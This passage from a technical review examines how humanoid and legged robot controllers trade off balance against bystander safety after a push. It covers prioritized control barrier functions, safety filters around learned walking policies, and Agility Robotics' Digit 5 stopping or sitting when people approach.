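A person-first rule must therefore also cover the fall, for instance by measuring the person's distance to every part of the robot until it stops moving. The landing at 0.40 m would then be acceptable only if the robot could turn its fall away from the person, as in Honda's simulations, or if the person had time to move.

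But this wider constraint may be impossible to satisfy. If every available step and fall would hit the person, a strict barrier at the top of the list rules out every command. Lee and colleagues avoid the problem by assuming that the robot can always stay out of the most dangerous region. A controller for a falling robot should replace the strict barrier with a quantity to minimize, such as the expected injury to people, and rank balance and hardware below it.

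### Weights, strict order and dropped constraints

Weighted slacks are the older approach. In *Control of Mobile Robots Using Barrier Functions Under Temporal Logic Specifications*, Srinivasan and Coogan (2019) gave each safety region its own slack and expressed priority only through the weights. The requirement to reach the goal had no slack. In their example, the goal lies inside two unsafe regions, and changing the weights changes how the robot's path divides between them. A path through the edges of both may be a sensible compromise when the regions are areas of a floor. If the goal were the capture point, though, the robot would always take the recovery step, and a person in the way could affect only how it reached that point.

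In *Proactive Hierarchical Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Prioritization in Close Human-Robot Interaction Scenarios* (2025), Maithani, Arab and colleagues applied ranked safety constraints to a robot arm near real people. The arm, a Franka Research 3, had to avoid a person's head and hand, which it tracked with a depth camera. Only the constraint for the hand had a slack. The arm consistently avoided the head, but it could touch the hand when the hand approached slowly.

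They also simulated a two-jointed arm with two obstacles approaching it. Without a slack, the arm's tip passed midway between them. Adding a slack on the less important obstacle made the tip pass closer to that one. Passing midway works well when there is room on both sides, but in the stepping example the midpoint lies outside both permitted ranges. A fixed arm can also stop without falling on anyone.

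In *Control Barrier Functions Solved with Hierarchical Quadratic Programming*, Luo, Jakobsen and colleagues (2026) argue that weights in a single quadratic program cannot enforce a strict order. They solve a sequence of programs, each restricted to the commands that are best for everything ranked above it. They tested this on a Franka arm guided by a handle, using a virtual force in place of a person. When the feel of the handle ranked first, the force at the handle stayed exactly as intended, but the arm exceeded its kinetic energy limit. Ranking the energy limit first kept the arm within it but changed how the handle felt.

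Collision avoidance ranks above both of these goals and has no slack, but it shares the top level with the limits on the joints' position, speed and torque. Luo and colleagues note that this level must leave at least one command available. They suggest guiding the operator away from situations where it doesn't, for instance through a virtual-reality headset, which a bystander would not be wearing.

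Arnström and Garofalo (2025) give a general definition of strict priority in *Prioritized Constraints in Optimization-Based Control*. Among all commands that satisfy the more important constraint, the controller keeps those that violate the less important one least. In the stepping example, this gives 0.40 m if the person comes first and 0.55 m if balance does. They prove that at least one command always remains as long as the most important constraint can be met by itself. Their software resolved six levels of constraints for a simulated car within its 10-millisecond control cycle.

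For that car, the controller ranks the mechanical limit on steering first because the car cannot exceed it. Limits on tyre slip, which keep the car under control, rank second, followed by staying on the road and then avoiding three obstacles. A car that loses its grip may be unable to avoid anything, so there is a case for ranking control above avoiding obstacles. The same reasoning would put a humanoid's balance above bystanders' safety, since a falling robot has little control over whom it hits. But a robot with that ranking would step into a person whenever doing so kept it upright, even if its fall would have missed them.

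A different approach is to drop some constraints completely and enforce the rest in full. Rousseas, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Feasibility Analysis and Constraint Selection in Optimization-Based Controllers*, object that a controller with slacks can violate many constraints slightly when the robot could have met most of them exactly. In the stepping example, equal weights make the controller violate both constraints when it could have met either one.

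The method first uses Farkas' lemma to check whether the constraints are compatible. Under this lemma, linear constraints conflict exactly when some combination of them adds up to a contradiction. In the stepping example, adding p ≤ 0.40 to −p ≤ −0.55 gives 0 ≤ −0.15, which is false, so no landing can satisfy both.

The software then looks for a large set of constraints that it can still enforce. In simulations, a robot had 30 seconds to reach a goal among 100 circular zones, half of them moving. The group's algorithms dropped about 2% of the zones on average and at most 15% at any moment. An established method did about as well on average but sometimes dropped 29%. With this many zones, the new algorithms took up to 0.075 s, nearly four cycles of a policy that runs 50 times a second. A stepping robot would have far fewer constraints to check.

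Dropping constraints would at least prevent the landing at 0.475 m. But the method is designed to keep as many constraints as possible, and here it can keep one whether it drops the constraint for the person or the one for balance. The designer therefore still has to specify which matters more. Rousseas and colleagues do let designers mark some constraints as hard, which means the software may never drop them.

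### Noticing the conflict before the push

All these methods respond to a conflict once it exists, but recent work also examines how conflicts lead to accidents. In *Ontology-Compiled Control Barrier Functions for Heterogeneous Robot Teams*, Wu, Ghoreishi and colleagues (2026) simulated a warehouse where drones and ground robots work among people who ignore them. Each robot has barrier constraints for nearby people, other robots and restricted zones. They prove that, under their assumptions about the robots' acceleration and braking, safety is lost only after a conflict in which a robot can meet each of its constraints alone but not all of them together.

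The simulation results were consistent with the proof. In all 466 cases where a robot and something else came too close, a conflict had occurred within the previous second. The same was true of only about 2–3% of all the moments the group checked, so a conflict is an informative warning sign. In more than half of the 466 cases, the robot was not moving toward whatever it came too close to. Many of the conflicts arose because people moved toward a robot.

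A conflict can also be unavoidable before any single barrier shows a problem. Wu and colleagues give the example of two robots approaching a third from opposite sides. Each barrier covers one pair and is calculated as if the middle robot could use its full braking power for that pair. Both barriers can be positive when a collision is already certain, because the middle robot cannot brake in two directions at once. A pushed humanoid with someone in front of it is in a similar position. A barrier for balance may be calculated as if the foot could go anywhere within reach, and a barrier for the person as if the robot could stop.

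When a conflict occurs, the warehouse robots fall back on a program that penalizes the square of every violation with the same weight. This rule puts the foot at 0.475 m. It does less harm in the warehouse, where the typical intrusion was 10–17% of the required distance and the robots don't fall over. The group lists priorities that favour people among its next steps. It also trained a policy with the safety filter running, after which the filter failed to find a permitted command 18–41% less often. Part of the solution may therefore be to keep robots out of situations that require a ranking.

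For the humanoid, the software could check for a conflict before anyone pushes the robot. A push that takes the capture point to 0.65 m requires the foot to land at 0.55 m, and the clearance adds 0.25 m, so there is no conflict if the person is at least 0.80 m away. If the person is at 0.65 m, the robot can recover without touching them as long as the capture point gets no farther than 0.50 m. In the pendulum model, that is a push of about 0.6 m/s instead of 0.8 m/s.

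A planner could use such numbers to slow the robot down or back it away when people come close. It has to act early because people move too. At 0.8 m/s, the top walking speed in the warehouse simulation, a person gets from 0.80 m to 0.65 m away in about 0.2 s. If the robot needs half a second to detect the person and start retreating at the same speed, it has to start reacting when they are 1.2 m away. In a crowd, the robot may have nowhere to retreat, so the designer still has to choose whether it should take the step or fall.

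## Safety filters around learned walking policies

Designers can also add a safety filter around a learned walking policy without changing the policy. They can filter the walking velocity given to the policy, the footholds (if the policy accepts them as input) or the joint commands it outputs.

| What the filter changes | What it can prevent | What happens after a push |
|---|---|---|
| Walking velocity | Walking into a person | The policy still chooses the recovery step |
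| Footholds | A planned step onto a person | The new foothold has to arrive before the foot lands, and the policy has to follow it |
| Joint commands | A limb hitting a person, even during a recovery step | The robot may fall because the filter held back its foot |

### Filtering the walking velocity

Most walking policies take a velocity command, and that command is the easiest place to add a filter. Yamaguchi, Bena and colleagues (2026) built such a filter for the G1 and Unitree's four-legged Go2 in *Layered Safety*. The software uses lidar scans to map the occupied parts of the floor, then turns the map into a barrier function h by solving Poisson's equation. The value of h is like the height of a stretched membrane with pressure from below, which is held at zero by the obstacles and bulges upward over the free floor between them.

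A planner plans a short way ahead and proposes a velocity, which a faster filter then corrects. Researchers rolled balls at the robots and compared using both layers with using each layer alone. The table gives the share of trials in which the robot avoided the balls.

| Test | Planner only | Fast filter only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go2, one ball at 1.0 m/s | 100% | 90% | 100% |
| Go2, one ball at 1.5 m/s | 60% | 30% | 100% |
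| Go2, two balls at 1.0 m/s | 70% | 40% | 90% |
| Go2, three balls at 1.5 m/s | 70% | 50% | 80% |
| G1, one ball at 1.1 m/s | 60% | 100% | 100% |

People walk at about these speeds, so the results are an encouraging sign that the robot could keep its distance from them. The group also showed the G1 avoiding someone who walked toward it, but gave no success rate for people and reported no push tests.

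A velocity filter does not restrain a recovery step, because the policy chooses that step. Suppose the filter has set a robot's commanded velocity to zero because someone is 0.65 m in front of it, and a push then sends the robot forward at 0.8 m/s. In Unitree's training code for the G1, departing from the velocity command for 0.3 s reduces discounted reward by at most about 14, while a fall reduces it by 165. Training therefore favours departing from the command if this cuts the risk of falling by more than about 8.5 percentage points.

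A command to back away could make the step longer, because the foot has to land beyond the capture point, and therefore closer to the person, to send the body backward.

Yamaguchi and colleagues prove that their filter keeps the real robot safe if the robot follows the filtered velocity accurately enough. The difference between the actual and the commanded velocity must shrink faster than the filter lets the robot use up its safety margin. The proof also covers only states in which

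h ≥ V/μ

where μ is a positive constant and V grows at least as fast as the square of the velocity error. A push of 0.8 m/s creates an error of that size at once. It can therefore take a robot near a person outside the guarantee before any software has responded.

The filter is more useful before the push, when it could enforce the 0.80 m distance from the earlier stepping example.

*SHIELD* (2025), an earlier filter from Caltech, also corrects the commands sent to a learned walking controller and leaves balance to that controller. According to *Constrained Whole-Body Tracking for Humanoid Robots* (Morton, Mohnot and Pavone, 2026), SHIELD adds a learned random correction to a simple velocity model to account for how the real robot differs from the model. It then enforces the barrier condition in expectation (on average over that randomness). If hard pushes are rare in the training data, they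 will barely change the average, even though bystanders most need protection when the robot is pushed hard.

### Moving the footholds

*Shield-Loco* (Shirwatkar, Sanokowski et al., 2026) filters the footholds of a Go2. One program plans the footholds from a user's commands, and a separate policy converts target positions for the feet into joint targets 50 times a second. The filter simulates the next five footsteps using the policy and a full physical model of the robot. If the simulated robot hits nothing, the filter leaves the plan unchanged. Otherwise, it looks for a similar plan without a collision.

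The search starts with 512 random variations of the plan. The filter shifts footholds that are too close to an obstacle, aiming for a clearance of 8 cm, then simulates every variation and gives it a score:

S = Σ γᵗ(rₜ − dₜ − M·cₜ) + γᴴV.

Here r is the reward from the policy's training, d is a penalty for feet near an obstacle, and c is 1 if any part of the robot touches an obstacle. M is a large number, γ is the discount, and V is a learned estimate of the score beyond the H simulated steps. The new plan is an average of the variations, with weights that rise exponentially with the score. After three rounds, the policy receives the first foothold of the final plan.

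The constraint is therefore a large penalty, and the method has no formal guarantee. The method does not penalize falls separately, although a falling robot would presumably earn little of the reward r. In cluttered simulated scenes, the filtered robot touched obstacles in about 30 time steps per episode. Two filters that modelled the robot as a unicycle did worse. The real Go2 completed all its runs among small objects, boxes and poles.

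More computing improved the plans but not always the robot's behaviour. These are the simulation results for a version that runs 20 searches side by side and swaps plans between them:

| Rounds of search | Computing time | Planning steps with a violation | Time steps with real contact |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 130 ms | 12.8 | 29.5 |
| 3 | 259 ms | 9.1 | 28.6 |
| 6 | 639 ms | 6.5 | 45.8 |

The plan had the fewest violations with six rounds, but the robot also hit obstacles most often, because it had already moved by the time the plan was ready. Shirwatkar and colleagues believe that any filter that plans in the background faces this trade-off.

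The delay is a bigger problem after a push. The filter runs at 3 Hz, so a planning cycle takes 0.33 s, slightly longer than a 0.3 s recovery step. The filter can't account for a push until the next cycle starts, and its search then takes about 0.26 s, so a revised foothold arrives between 0.26 and 0.59 s after the push. If pushes come at random moments, only about one revised foothold in eight arrives before the foot lands, and even those arrive when the foot is almost on the floor.

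Meanwhile the policy keeps running at 50 Hz with the old footholds. It can step on them, which may not stop the fall, or it can step somewhere else. The Go2's policy sometimes took intermediate steps that weren't in the plan, and most of the remaining contacts came from these steps and from legs swinging between safe footholds. A recovery step could easily be another unplanned step.

To avoid the delay, the filter could simulate pushes from several directions in advance and store a safe foothold for each, so that the policy could use the right one immediately. Shirwatkar and colleagues did not test this, and they report no experiments with pushes or people. Their filter also needs to know the position and shape of every obstacle beforehand. It avoided a moving ball in simulation, but they give no success rate. A person walking at 0.8 m/s moves 0.26 m during one planning cycle, which is three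 times the filter's clearance.

### Training with the filter on

A policy can also learn to behave as if the filter were there. In *CBF-RL*, Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025) run a barrier filter during training and then remove it. If the policy proposes a velocity v that breaks the barrier condition, the simulated robot carries out the nearest permitted one:

v_safe = v + (b − a·v)a/‖a‖², with a = ∇h and b = −αh.

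This is the exact solution of the filter's quadratic program when there is only one barrier, so it is cheap enough to calculate for 4,096 simulated robots at once. The policy also receives a penalty for needing the correction:

min(a·v − b, 0) + exp(−‖v − v_safe‖²/σ²) − 1.

The earlier wheeled robot's filter cut a proposed speed of 1 m/s toward a person to 0.25 m/s. The first term is therefore −0.75, and with σ = 0.5 the other terms add about −0.89. The policy loses reward for proposing a dangerous speed even though the filter prevented any harm.

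The group tested the two parts separately on a simulated point that had to reach a goal without hitting obstacles or walls. The table shows success rates in 1,000 random layouts.

| Training | With the filter at run time | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Filter and penalty | 99.0% | 92.7% |
| Penalty only | Not tested | 91.9% |
| Filter only | 98.8% | 38.7% |
| Neither | Not tested | 51.4% |

The policy trained with only a safety filter did worse once the filter was removed than a policy trained with no protection. The filter had corrected the policy's dangerous proposed actions throughout training, so training did little to discourage them. An engineer who trains a robot this way and later switches off the filter, perhaps to save computing time, could make the robot more dangerous than if it had been trained without one.

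Without a run-time filter, most of the benefit seems to come from the penalty. Adding the training filter improved success by only 0.8 percentage points, which could be chance in a test of this size. With random disturbances to the point's motion, the difference was 4.1 points (91.7% versus 87.6%). That is too large to be sampling error, although another training run might give a different gap.

These figures don't measure balance, because a point can't fall over. Yang and colleagues also trained walking policies that ran without a filter on a real G1. One policy slowed or turned the robot when its velocity command would have taken it into an obstacle that its camera had located. Another was trained to climb stairs with a barrier based on the distance between the swinging foot and the next riser (the vertical face of a step). It climbed steps 0.3 m high, on which a policy trained without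 the barrier stumbled. The group reports no success rates for these demonstrations and no tests with people or pushes.

The stair barrier is close to what a bystander needs, because it keeps a swinging foot from hitting something in front of it. A designer could define the same barrier around a person's shin instead of a stair riser. But the G1 climbed the stairs by feel, estimating their height and depth from its own joints and motion. That works because stairs are regular, but a robot can't feel where a person's leg is until its foot hits the leg. The policy would need the leg's position as an input, and training would have to include pushes with people in the way.

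A policy trained like this could account for both balance and the nearby person in each decision, 50 times a second, with no filter to stop its foot in mid-step. It might learn to recover sideways when someone is in front. But its actions would no longer get a final check. In the point test, removing the run-time filter raised the failure rate from 1.0% to 7.3%.

### Filtering the joint commands

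Morton and colleagues filtered both the input and the output of a policy. They used two existing policies, TWIST2 and SONIC, that make a G1 copy a reference motion, such as the movements of a person in a virtual-reality headset. One filter corrects the reference motion before the policy receives it. The other calculates the torques that the policy's joint commands would produce, corrects those torques and converts them back into joint commands.

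In one simulated test, the robot had to cross its arms without letting them collide. In another, it had to make a karate chop above a table without touching it. The results table shows the share of time the robot spent violating these constraints, averaged over 100 trials with different speeds and settings.

| Filter | Arm crossing, TWIST2 | Arm crossing, SONIC | Chop, TWIST2 | Chop, SONIC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
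| None | 37.6% | 37.7% | 20.6% | 18.9% |
| Reference only | 8.5% | 7.5% | 12.6% | 7.6% |
| Joint commands only | 0.35% | 1.24% | 0.28% | 3.10% |
| Both | 0.02% | 0.00% | 0.05% | 0.29% |

In the chopping motion, the reference stayed above the table, but the robot's hand overshot the reference. The deepest violation averaged 10 cm with TWIST2 and 6.5 cm with SONIC. If the table had been a person, the robot would have hit them even if a planner had kept every command clear of them.

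Filtering the joint commands can restrain a recovery step because every leg movement passes through the filter. To protect balance, the filter prioritizes preserving the forces under the feet, then the motion of the hands and other tracked parts, and then posture. But Morton and colleagues say the method does not yet account for disturbances that would make the robot fall. They tested the filter only with both feet on the ground and report no tests with pushes or with people as obstacles.

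A filter of this kind can cause a fall even if it allows the foot to land where it needs to. Suppose the foot is moving at 2.2 m/s and needs to land 5 cm short of the zone around a person. A barrier with α = 10 per second limits the foot's speed to ten times its remaining distance from the zone, so the foot starts to slow 22 cm from the zone and the step takes 0.07 s longer. In the pendulum model, the distance to the capture point grows during that delay from 0.65 m to about 0.82 m, which is more than the robot's longest step of 0.7 m.

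With α = 30, the delay is only about 0.002 s, but the foot has to brake at up to 66 m/s² instead of 22 m/s². If the motors can't brake that hard, the foot enters the zone. A designer who tunes α for slow arm movements could therefore choose a value that makes recovery steps fail.

The group's stability constraint has a related weakness. It keeps the centre of mass above the support area, which is enough for a robot that is standing still or moving slowly. Just after a push that sets the robot moving forward at 0.8 m/s, its centre of mass is still above the ankle, 0.2 m behind the toes. A barrier with α = 5 permits speeds up to 1 m/s there, so the robot satisfies the constraint. But its capture point is already 0.24 m ahead of the ankle, beyond the toes, so it will fall unless it steps. A constraint for push recovery would have to use the capture point instead.

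Filters can also fail when the robot has not been pushed. When an obstacle approached a standing robot, the reference filter had no solution because it does not allow feet on the ground to move. Morton and colleagues add a second filter, based on a simple walking model, that triggers a footstep planner when the robot needs to move away. They say this is safe in most cases but not guaranteed to be.

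In another simulation, the robot had to pass under an obstacle at head height. It could crouch forward, which was stable, or bend backward, which was not. A barrier filter checks only the next instant, so it can avoid the obstacle by starting to bend backward, which can make the robot fall.

### When the filter and the policy work against each other

In *Filter-Aware Fine-Tuning for Safe Humanoid Whole-Body Tracking*, Mohnot, Helten and colleagues (2026) studied how a safety filter affects a policy trained without one. A real G1 humanoid had to follow a reaching motion that passed through a basketball, while a filter on its joint commands kept it away from the ball. When the robot ran a version of TWIST2, it thrashed so violently that operators had to use the emergency stop in 5 of 10 trials.

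The reference motion still includes a hand position that the filter blocks. When the filter holds the hand back, the tracking error remains, so the policy reaches forward again and the filter corrects it again. The corrections also disturb the rest of the body. In one simulation, a correction to protect the torso was followed by a sharp forward bend and a raised knee. Changes in which foot is on the ground can then make the filter's calculations less accurate.

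This resembles the proposed explanation for the robots that thrashed on ropes, in which something outside the policy kept its corrections from working. It shows that a policy can thrash on real hardware when something keeps blocking its commands, though it doesn't confirm that this happened to the robots on ropes. Near a person, a filter with this fault could replace one controlled movement with many uncontrolled ones. An emergency stop would then add another risk, because the robot might collapse.

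To address this, the group continued training with the filter on. The policy receives a history of recent corrections and a description of the nearest constraint, including which changes to the policy's commands would violate it. Training also penalizes the policy for needing corrections. Afterward, none of the 10 trials needed an emergency stop, and the share of time in violation fell from 47% to 8%. SONIC needed no emergency stops with or without the extra training. The training reduced its share of time in violation from 7.6% to 5.2% but increased its tracking error from 5.5 to 12.2 cm.

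Information about the constraint reduced violations more than the penalties did, at least for TWIST2. In simulated household scenes, the robot was in violation 19.3% of the time when trained with the filter alone, 15.5% with the penalties added, 5.0% with the information added instead, and 1.7% with both. For SONIC, adding both reduced violations much less, from 14.2% to 11.3%.

Mohnot and colleagues used no people as obstacles and report no push tests. Their method is promising for recovery steps because it could teach a policy what to do when the filter blocks the foothold it would otherwise use. So far, the policy learns to adjust a reaching motion near an obstacle, which allows much more time to react than a fall does.

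### What the guarantees assume

The barrier condition keeps a robot safe only if the software correctly predicts how commands change h. Lee, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Safety-Critical Whole-Body Control for Humanoid Robots*, add a margin for prediction errors. Their filter corrects joint velocities on TOCABI, a 1.8 m, 100 kg humanoid with a conventional controller instead of a learned policy. It requires

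ḣ ≥ −αh + ‖∇h‖²/ε

where a smaller ε gives a larger margin. For the wheeled robot, this lowers the permitted speed by 1/ε. If the robot approaches the person faster than commanded by a speed d, h can fall to (1/ε − d)/α. With α and ε both at 10, the robot stays out of the forbidden zone as long as the error is no more than 0.1 m/s. An extra 0.8 m/s from a push would take it up to 7 cm inside.

In simulations where the robot's parts were 20% heavier than the controller's model assumed, ordinary barriers prevented only about half of the collisions between the hands and the torso. Adding the margin prevented all of them when ε was 10 and α was 30 or less. On the real robot, the hand stayed outside the zone around a box in all four attempts with ε at 30. With the smaller margin at ε = 50, it entered the zone in all three attempts, by up to 8 cm. The guarantee therefore depends on choosing a margin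 large enough for the disturbances that occur. The experiments did not include pushes or use people as obstacles.

TOCABI's balance controller limits the forces at the robot's feet to keep them from slipping or tipping. The TOCABI group warns that the robot may still lose its balance if the floor's height or friction is uncertain, and suggests combining this filter with learned policies, which handle such uncertainty better.

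Sensing is another weak point. Mohnot's group tracked the basketball with motion-capture cameras, and TOCABI located the box using visual markers. Morton's group assumed that the filter knew the shape and position of every obstacle. People in a crowd wear no markers and can be partly hidden. The Caltech experiments used onboard lidar and a camera, which are closer to what a robot at a public show would have, but both systems used simplified maps or shapes that would not distinguish a shin from a chair leg.

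The filter's optimization problem must also have a solution. It always had one on TOCABI, and the filter's designers credit the many spare joints in the robot's upper body. An arm can usually reach around an obstacle, but a foot that has to catch a falling robot may have only one place to land. The filters from Morton's and Mohnot's groups use slack variables, so they always return a command, but it may be unsafe. In the simulated household scenes, a TWIST2 policy trained without a filter violated the safety constraints 24% of the time with the filter running.

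All these methods work best while the robot is upright. Once it is falling, a filter that assumes its feet are fixed to the floor will miscalculate what its motors can do. In the rod model of a falling G1, the top of the robot reaches someone 0.65 m away at 2.3 m/s. A barrier with α = 10 would permit that speed only at a distance of 0.23 m or more, but the joint motors may be unable to slow the fall. The filter would then allow the violation and keep making small corrections, possibly pulling back an arm that could have changed the direction of the fall.

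None of these systems includes a handover to a fall controller. A robot that works near people would need one, and the filter would have to send the person's position to that controller before blocking the recovery step.

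## How Agility's Digit stops without falling

A robot can avoid many of these conflicts if it settles into a stable position before anyone comes close. Agility Robotics, a company in Oregon, is trying to build this behavior into Digit, a two-legged robot that moves bins and parts in warehouses and factories. When the newest version, Digit 5, detects a person nearby, it should move out of the way, stop or sit down.

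### Why the first safety controller made Digit fall

Agility Robotics' *Built for the Real World* reports that the third generation of Digit had only a remote emergency stop. Engineers then added a safety controller outside the robot, but communication problems could make the robot fall, which created risks the company had not accounted for.

Agility doesn't explain the fall, but it probably came from a rule that works well on ordinary machines. Safety controllers usually treat a lost signal as a command to stop and cut the power, since a broken cable could otherwise leave nobody able to stop the machine. A conveyor belt stands still without power, but Digit collapses, so a radio fault could make it fall when nobody was in danger.

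The machinery standard IEC 60204-1 defines three categories of stop, which differ in what happens to the power:

| Category | Power to the motors | Effect on a standing humanoid |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Goes off immediately | It collapses |
| 1 | Stays on until the machine has halted, then goes off | It collapses at the end unless it has reached a pose that is stable without power |
| 2 | Stays on during and after the stop | It keeps balancing and may still take a recovery step |

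An emergency stop has to be Category 0 or 1, and both cut the power. *HUMANOID safety TECHNICAL TALK*, from the robot electronics supplier Synapticon, sums up the assumption behind Category 0 as "power off equals safe". But a humanoid can fall when it loses power, and according to Machine Design's *Beyond the Collision*, the fall may be more dangerous than whatever prompted the stop.

Agility next put a safety controller inside the robot. This is a small industrial computer, separate from the main one, that can step in when the main software has a bug or makes a bad decision. The company also added a Category 1 stop, which lets Digit halt in a controlled way before the power goes off or when it loses communication. Agility announced both features in March 2025, along with emergency stop buttons on the robot and on a wireless pendant.

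The announcement doesn't specify Digit's pose at the end of a Category 1 stop. It says the emergency stop button halts all movement immediately, but a robot that literally did this in mid-stride would topple, so the button presumably triggers the controlled stop.

A controlled stop also needs working balance software. If that software has crashed, the safety controller cannot use it to lower the robot. The controller would need simple balance software of its own, or motor electronics that keep the joints from giving way suddenly. Synapticon's *Humanoid Robot Safety* describes such electronics, which damp the joints so that an unavoidable fall becomes a controlled movement. Agility does not seem to have disclosed whether Digit has either safeguard.

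The company did not consider the new stop system enough to protect people. Every Digit at a customer's site has worked behind physical barriers. That limits how many robots a customer can use. Agility's chief business officer, Daniel Diez, said in Claims Journal's *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (2026) that a warehouse could not hold 150 robots if each one needed its own plexiglass enclosure.

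### What Digit 5 does when it detects someone

Agility wants to replace the barriers with what it calls cooperative safety, in which robots and people share a space but stay a safe distance apart. Melonee Wise, then the company's chief product officer, contrasted this with collaborative safety, in which a person and a robot can handle the same object at once. According to Tech Briefs (2025), Wise told an industry conference that no humanoid was yet cooperatively safe. Wise added that wheeled warehouse robots stay safe mainly by not touching anything, but a humanoid has to touch things to be useful.

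Agility Robotics announced Digit 5 on 15 September 2026 in *Agility Unveils Digit 5 Humanoid Robot Built for Cooperatively Safe Work* (2026). The robot is 1.81 m tall, weighs 129 kg and can carry 22.7 kg, according to 凤凰网's *Agility发布Digit 5人形机器人* (2026). Its weight is about twice that of the average humanoid and nearly three times the 45 kg that New Equipment Digest's *Digit* gives for an early version.

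The early Digit paused when it detected a person in its path, then walked around them. In Digit 5, detection runs on NVIDIA's IGX Thor, a computer with built-in safety hardware. Part of its chip, the "safety island", has its own power, clock and connections, so according to NVIDIA, a crash in the main processor should not disable it. A separate safety controller triggers graded responses when someone enters a danger zone. The robot also uses lights and sounds to warn people before it moves.

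The announcement lists the responses as "autonomously avoiding, stopping or assuming a seated position" (quoted in Tangermann, 2026, *Scientists Create New Humanoid Robot That Flinches in Fear*). In the promotional video, a person comes around a corner and the robot drops to its knees. Pras Velagapudi, Agility's chief technology officer, told Ars Technica that the response varies "depending on exactly what sort of human presence is detected". Фокин (2026) reports in *Андроид Agility Robotics присел при опасном сближении с людьми* that the robot stops or sits when someone comes dangerously close.

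Agility does not seem to have published its rule for choosing a response, or any detection distances or reaction times, but the differences between the responses suggest a likely rule. Walking around someone interrupts the work least but needs free floor space. Stopping is quick, but the robot still has to keep its balance. Sitting takes longest and leaves the robot most stable, so it makes sense when a person is approaching and there is still time to sit.

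### Why sitting is safer than standing still

Most of the energy in a walking humanoid comes from its height. Suppose Digit 5's centre of mass is 1 m above the floor when it stands and 0.5 m when it sits. At a walking speed of 1 m/s, its kinetic energy is about 65 joules, and stopping removes all of it. Sitting down removes about another 630 joules that a fall could otherwise release.

A seated robot also can't fall as far outward. The robot could hit someone up to 1.8 m away if it fell while standing, but only about 1.1 m away if it fell from a seated height of 1.1 m.

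Digit is also harder to push over when it sits. In the pendulum model, a standing Digit 5 with its toes 0.2 m ahead of its centre of mass could absorb a push that changed its speed by about 0.63 m/s, an impulse of 81 newton-seconds, before it had to step. If its support extends 0.3 m forward when it sits, it could absorb a change of 1.3 m/s, or an impulse of about 170 newton-seconds.

Even when Digit is standing, its 129 kg mass gives it some protection against being knocked over. The hardest blows in the *Booster Lab* tests, about 53 newton-seconds, would change its speed by only 0.4 m/s, so it would not have to step. But a robot that heavy also does more harm if it falls on someone.

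Sitting helps mainly because the robot no longer needs to balance. A robot that stops on its feet has to keep its motors on, so it is in effect making a Category 2 stop, and a hard push can still make it step suddenly. If the seated pose is stable without power, the safety controller can switch the motors off. The robot then can't step into anyone, and it doesn't have far to fall.

The walking software has to stop too, because a policy trained only to stand and walk could thrash when the robot kneels, much as REK's robot did in mid-air. Agility used Isaac Lab in developing Digit's control software, according to NVIDIA's *Humanoid Robot ‘Digit’ Powered by Whole-Body Control Foundation Model*.

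This design gives up some working time to protect people, so the robot rarely has to choose between a person's safety and its own balance. The lost time can be considerable. If people come close 30 times an hour and each interruption takes 10 seconds, the robot loses 5 minutes an hour. A customer might want to shorten the detection distance, which would leave the robot less time to sit down.

### How early the robot has to react

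A rough calculation shows how much warning the robot needs to sit down safely. Suppose someone walks toward it at 1.6 m/s, a speed that safety engineers commonly assume. The robot takes 0.3 s to detect them, 0.8 s to stop from a walking speed of 1 m/s and 2 s to sit. When it has finished sitting, the person should still be far enough away that it wouldn't hit them if it fell. These figures are illustrative and do not come from Agility.

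| Response | Time | Distance the two close | Reach of a fall afterward | Detection distance needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walking robot stops | 1.1 s | 2.5 m | 1.8 m | 4.3 m |
| Walking robot stops, then sits | 3.1 s | 5.7 m | 1.1 m | 6.8 m |
| Standing robot sits | 2.3 s | 3.7 m | 1.1 m | 4.8 m |

In an open hall, cameras can easily detect a person 7 m away, but corners, shelves and stacks of bins make this harder. If a worker steps out 2 m in front of the walking robot and neither changes course, they collide after about 0.8 s, while the robot is still moving at 0.3 m/s. Most people would stop or step aside, and the robot's warning sounds may help, but someone carrying a large box might not see the robot.

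The corner scene in Agility's promotional video is therefore a demanding case, but the video does not show how many attempts it took or how the robot behaves when the person arrives unexpectedly.

Sensors in the building could give earlier warning. In October 2026, Agility partnered with FORT Robotics, a company that makes safety equipment for robots. *Agility Robotics Wants To Make 500 Humanoid Robots Safe, Not Just One* (Koetsier, 2026) describes a handheld stop control and systems that give Digit information beyond what its own sensors provide.

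FORT is also one of the companies developing safety software from an NVIDIA design that tracks people with fixed cameras. The design discards data that arrives too late. If a camera is blocked or the lights dim, the system falls back on the robot's own safety functions. In NVIDIA's example with an automated forklift, the system can also mute those functions when the cameras show that nobody is in the loading area. A humanoid that used this option near people would depend on the building's cameras to detect anyone who walked in.

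### When someone is already close

Suppose Digit 5 has stopped and is standing still to let a worker pass 0.65 m in front of it, and a cart hits it from behind. If the push is hard enough, the robot must either step into the worker or risk falling on them, and Agility has not explained which of these its safety controller would allow. Sitting down earlier would have avoided the choice, if the robot had had time to do it.

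Starting to sit at this distance could itself be dangerous. When a robot kneels, its knees move forward and could hit the worker's shins or come down on the worker's feet. It may be better for the robot to stay still until the worker has passed, or to back away before sitting.

The robot can also fall while sitting down. As it kneels, its weight may shift onto its toes before its knees reach the floor, which briefly leaves it with a small support area. With its legs folded, it can't take a quick step to recover. Its centre of mass is lower, so the fall would be less severe than one from standing, but it could still hurt someone nearby.

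A 22.7 kg load held 0.4 m in front of the robot moves the combined centre of mass forward by about 6 cm. This reduces the largest forward push that a standing Digit 5 can absorb without stepping, from 0.63 to about 0.44 m/s. The robot also has to deal with the load before it sits, and dropping it could injure someone. Wise listed payload control among seven problems to solve before humanoids can leave their enclosures.

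The robot may also fail to detect a person. The safety controller Agility announced in 2025 meets performance level d, which ISO 13849 defines as less than one dangerous failure per million hours. A fleet of 500 robots working 20 hours a day reaches a million hours in 100 days, so at that maximum rate it would have about one such failure every three months. A failure can hurt someone only if it happens when the robot needs the safety function.

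That rating does not show how often the AI overlooks someone. A detector can miss a worker crouching behind a cart even when all the hardware is working. If each of the 500 robots encounters 100 people a day and misses one in 10,000, the fleet misses five people a day. Agility's principles for AI safety include measurable detection performance and continued monitoring after deployment, but the company does not seem to have published a miss rate for Digit 5.

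### Four legs or wheels instead

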